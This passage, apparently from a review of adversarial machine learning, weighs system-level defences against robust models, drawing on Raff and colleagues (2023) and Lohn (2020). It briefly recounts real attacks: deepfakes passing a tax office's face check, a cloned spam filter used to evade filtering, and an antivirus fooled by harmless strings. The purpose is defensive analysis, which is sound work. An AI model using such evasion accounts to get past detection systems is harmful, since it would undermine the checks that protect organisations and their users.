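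### Protecting the system instead of the model

Besides its model, a system has sensors, ordinary software, fixed rules and often people who check the results. Lohn (2020), in a primer for CSET, argued that robustness to attack was most likely to come from the system as a whole, through redundant components and opportunities for people to intervene, because attackers were easily defeating the models' own defences.

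*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) goes further and advises most companies against building robust models for now. Attacks are usually too rare to justify the lost accuracy, as the break-even rates for image classifiers also suggest. An attacker who has the model's weights has often already broken into the company's computers and has easier ways to do harm. For instance, someone able to alter a hospital's scans unnoticed could change the diagnosis in the patient's record instead. In one realistic test, attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time when the attacker lacked full knowledge of the model, compared with 100% when the attacker had it.

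Some of these points are weaker than they look. If each attempt had an independent 33% chance of success, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Many companies also build on public backbones, so an attacker may know much of the model without breaking in. Raff and colleagues estimate that a robust model takes 100 to over 1,000 times the usual computation, far above the factor of nine that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for ten-step training. Expertise may be a greater obstacle than computation. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

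They recommend measures that hinder attacks or help detect them, rather than a robust model. A company can require users to register with a credit card or a cryptographic key, add fixed rules that are hard to get around, and replace the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. It can also estimate how often attacks occur by having people check a random sample of the model's answers. If people check 3,000 random inputs and find no attacks, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, because at that rate a sample this size would contain at least one attack 95% of the time. The company can then compare this estimate with its own break-even rate.

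Raff and colleagues reviewed eight incidents and demonstrations that others had described as real-world attacks. In the most costly case, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face-recognition check and obtained $77 million through false invoices. In-person registration and a cryptographic key would have made this much harder. Adversarial training against tiny perturbations would probably not have helped, because the faces belonged to the people the criminals were impersonating.

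In another case, researchers copied a company's spam filter by studying information it added to emails, then used the copy to design messages that got past the filter. Raff and colleagues considered the risk low because the company's other checks still worked. Multiple checks help only if they fail on different inputs. Hoffman notes that models trained in different ways can learn the same misleading clues, and suggests combining models that look at different kinds of data.

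Raff and colleagues saw few alternatives to a more robust model for Cylance's antivirus product, which was fooled with harmless strings. Anyone could buy the product and study it at home, so registration and secrecy offered little protection. They also recommended robust models for governments, banks and companies that supply models to many others, because successful attacks on them are especially valuable to attackers.

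Raff and colleagues disagree with Hoffman mostly about where to put the protection. Registration, audits and backup checks are design decisions too, and Hoffman also recommends defences outside the model. Raff and colleagues say the model is a minor target now, but they expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest option left as companies close the easier routes. They therefore advise every company to include robustness in its long-term plans.
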